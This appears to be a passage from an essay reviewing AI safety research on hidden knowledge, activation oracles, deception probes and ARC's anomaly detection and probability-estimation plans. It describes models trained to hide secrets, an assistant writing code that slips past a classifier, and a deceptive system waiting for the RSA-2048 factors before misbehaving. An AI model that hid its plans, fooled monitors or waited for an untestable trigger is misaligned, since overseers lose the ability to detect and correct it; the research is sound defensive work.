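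In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues studied models that hide what they know. One gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction it would not reveal, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to discover each secret.

In two of the three settings, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with simple tricks, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is" and letting the model finish. Reading activations helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret in its calculations. The researchers had trained each model to hide one simple fact, and they acknowledge that ordinary conversation might have uncovered it. A model that learned over long and varied training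 to hide its plans could be much harder to question.

A model's probabilities can also reflect a fact that its answer doesn't mention. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed words in models' answers while the models were still writing. All 19 models gave lower probabilities to the text after the change, but almost none reported tampering. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typing mistake.

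The nearest thing to ARC's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models for general use. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on the activations of a model with a secret can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it should reveal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles' stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty in the activations, which is a serious weakness for risk labels because they depend on accurate probabilities.

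None of these experiments compared a model's hidden forecast with what later happened. The secrets were a word, an instruction or a gender, and whether each conclusion followed was already settled. This gap in the evidence matters less for deliberate harm. If an agent deletes the backups because it expects an attack, that expectation exists when it deletes them, and a judge could in principle detect it then. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected deceptive intent, often sooner than classifiers that use only text. Detecting intent would be enough to stop the agent, even if nobody could tell when the attack would come.

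### Two reasons for looking harmless

ARC hopes to avoid relying on a model's answers about itself. Its method for separating benign outputs from outputs selected to look benign, mechanistic anomaly detection, examines how the model produced each output.

In the vault, the cameras normally show a diamond because there is one. If a robber has tampered with them, they show a diamond for a different reason, even though the footage is identical. A detector would learn the usual reason from cases that people trust and flag any new case where that reason doesn't explain the footage. Applied to the login system, it would pass code that looks sound because the assistant set out to write a secure login, but flag code that looks sound because the assistant worked out what the classifier would miss.

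The evidence so far is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many ways to detect unusual internal behavior in models that make systematic mistakes under certain conditions. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone uses them where a mistake would be serious.

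False alarms are one obstacle, because an honest engineer's new idea may also look good for an unfamiliar reason. The method also does little about accidents, and neither does approving each step in advance. An agent that deletes backups it mistakenly thinks are useless is doing an ordinary cleanup.

### A signal that no test will contain

A deceptive system could also wait for a signal that developers can't reproduce. In an example from Christiano, an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers could easily check the factors if they had them, but finding them may take computers that don't exist yet. Any test inputs written today have an astronomically small chance of including the right factors. The estimated probability of catastrophe would therefore be tiny, and training the system to reduce that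 estimate would hardly affect its plan.

ARC answers that the estimate should use everything the system knows. If the system expects someone to find the factors eventually, the estimate should include that expectation. ARC's example is a system that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. If the formula is a random one with 100 clauses, each of which holds for seven-eighths of inputs, a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. If training selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, this estimate is far too low. But the training process must have had the information needed to select that formula. ARC hopes to build up the estimate alongside the model, adding the information training uses at each stage.

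David Matolcsi, who spent a year working at ARC, doubts that this solves the problem. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers two meanings of "what the model knows." One is whatever the training process built into the model, but he writes that he never understood what it would mean to know as much as that process. The other is the probability that a scheming model itself gives to its signal appearing. Extracting that number would be very useful, but Matolcsi argues that it is no different from extracting the model's belief about the color of a ball when the model withholds it, which is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The number is also part of the model's planning on one particular occasion, so calculations about a distribution of inputs don't help to find it.

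ARC had already acknowledged in 2024 that this part of its plan was closely related to eliciting latent knowledge. ARC hopes to follow the training process, which would avoid having to question the finished model. This partly answers Matolcsi, but ARC has described it as a hope, without a worked-out method, so his objection still stands.

He also points out that some of the relevant facts are about the world rather than the model. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three rare properties at once, the risk depends on how often those properties occur together in real prompts. Multiplying their separate frequencies could give a badly wrong estimate, as with the two backups that a single stolen password could delete. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it can't always settle such questions and aims only to know as much as the model does. That could be enough to catch a model that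 is waiting for a chance to misbehave, but not to predict an accident that the model doesn't predict either.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about mechanistic anomaly detection, at least as one of several safety methods. It could avoid the RSA-2048 problem by checking how the system behaves when the factors appear, without having to estimate years ahead how likely that is. The detector would then have to check each output before anyone used it, so it would need to be much faster than the classifier ARC first described, which was too slow to run on every output.
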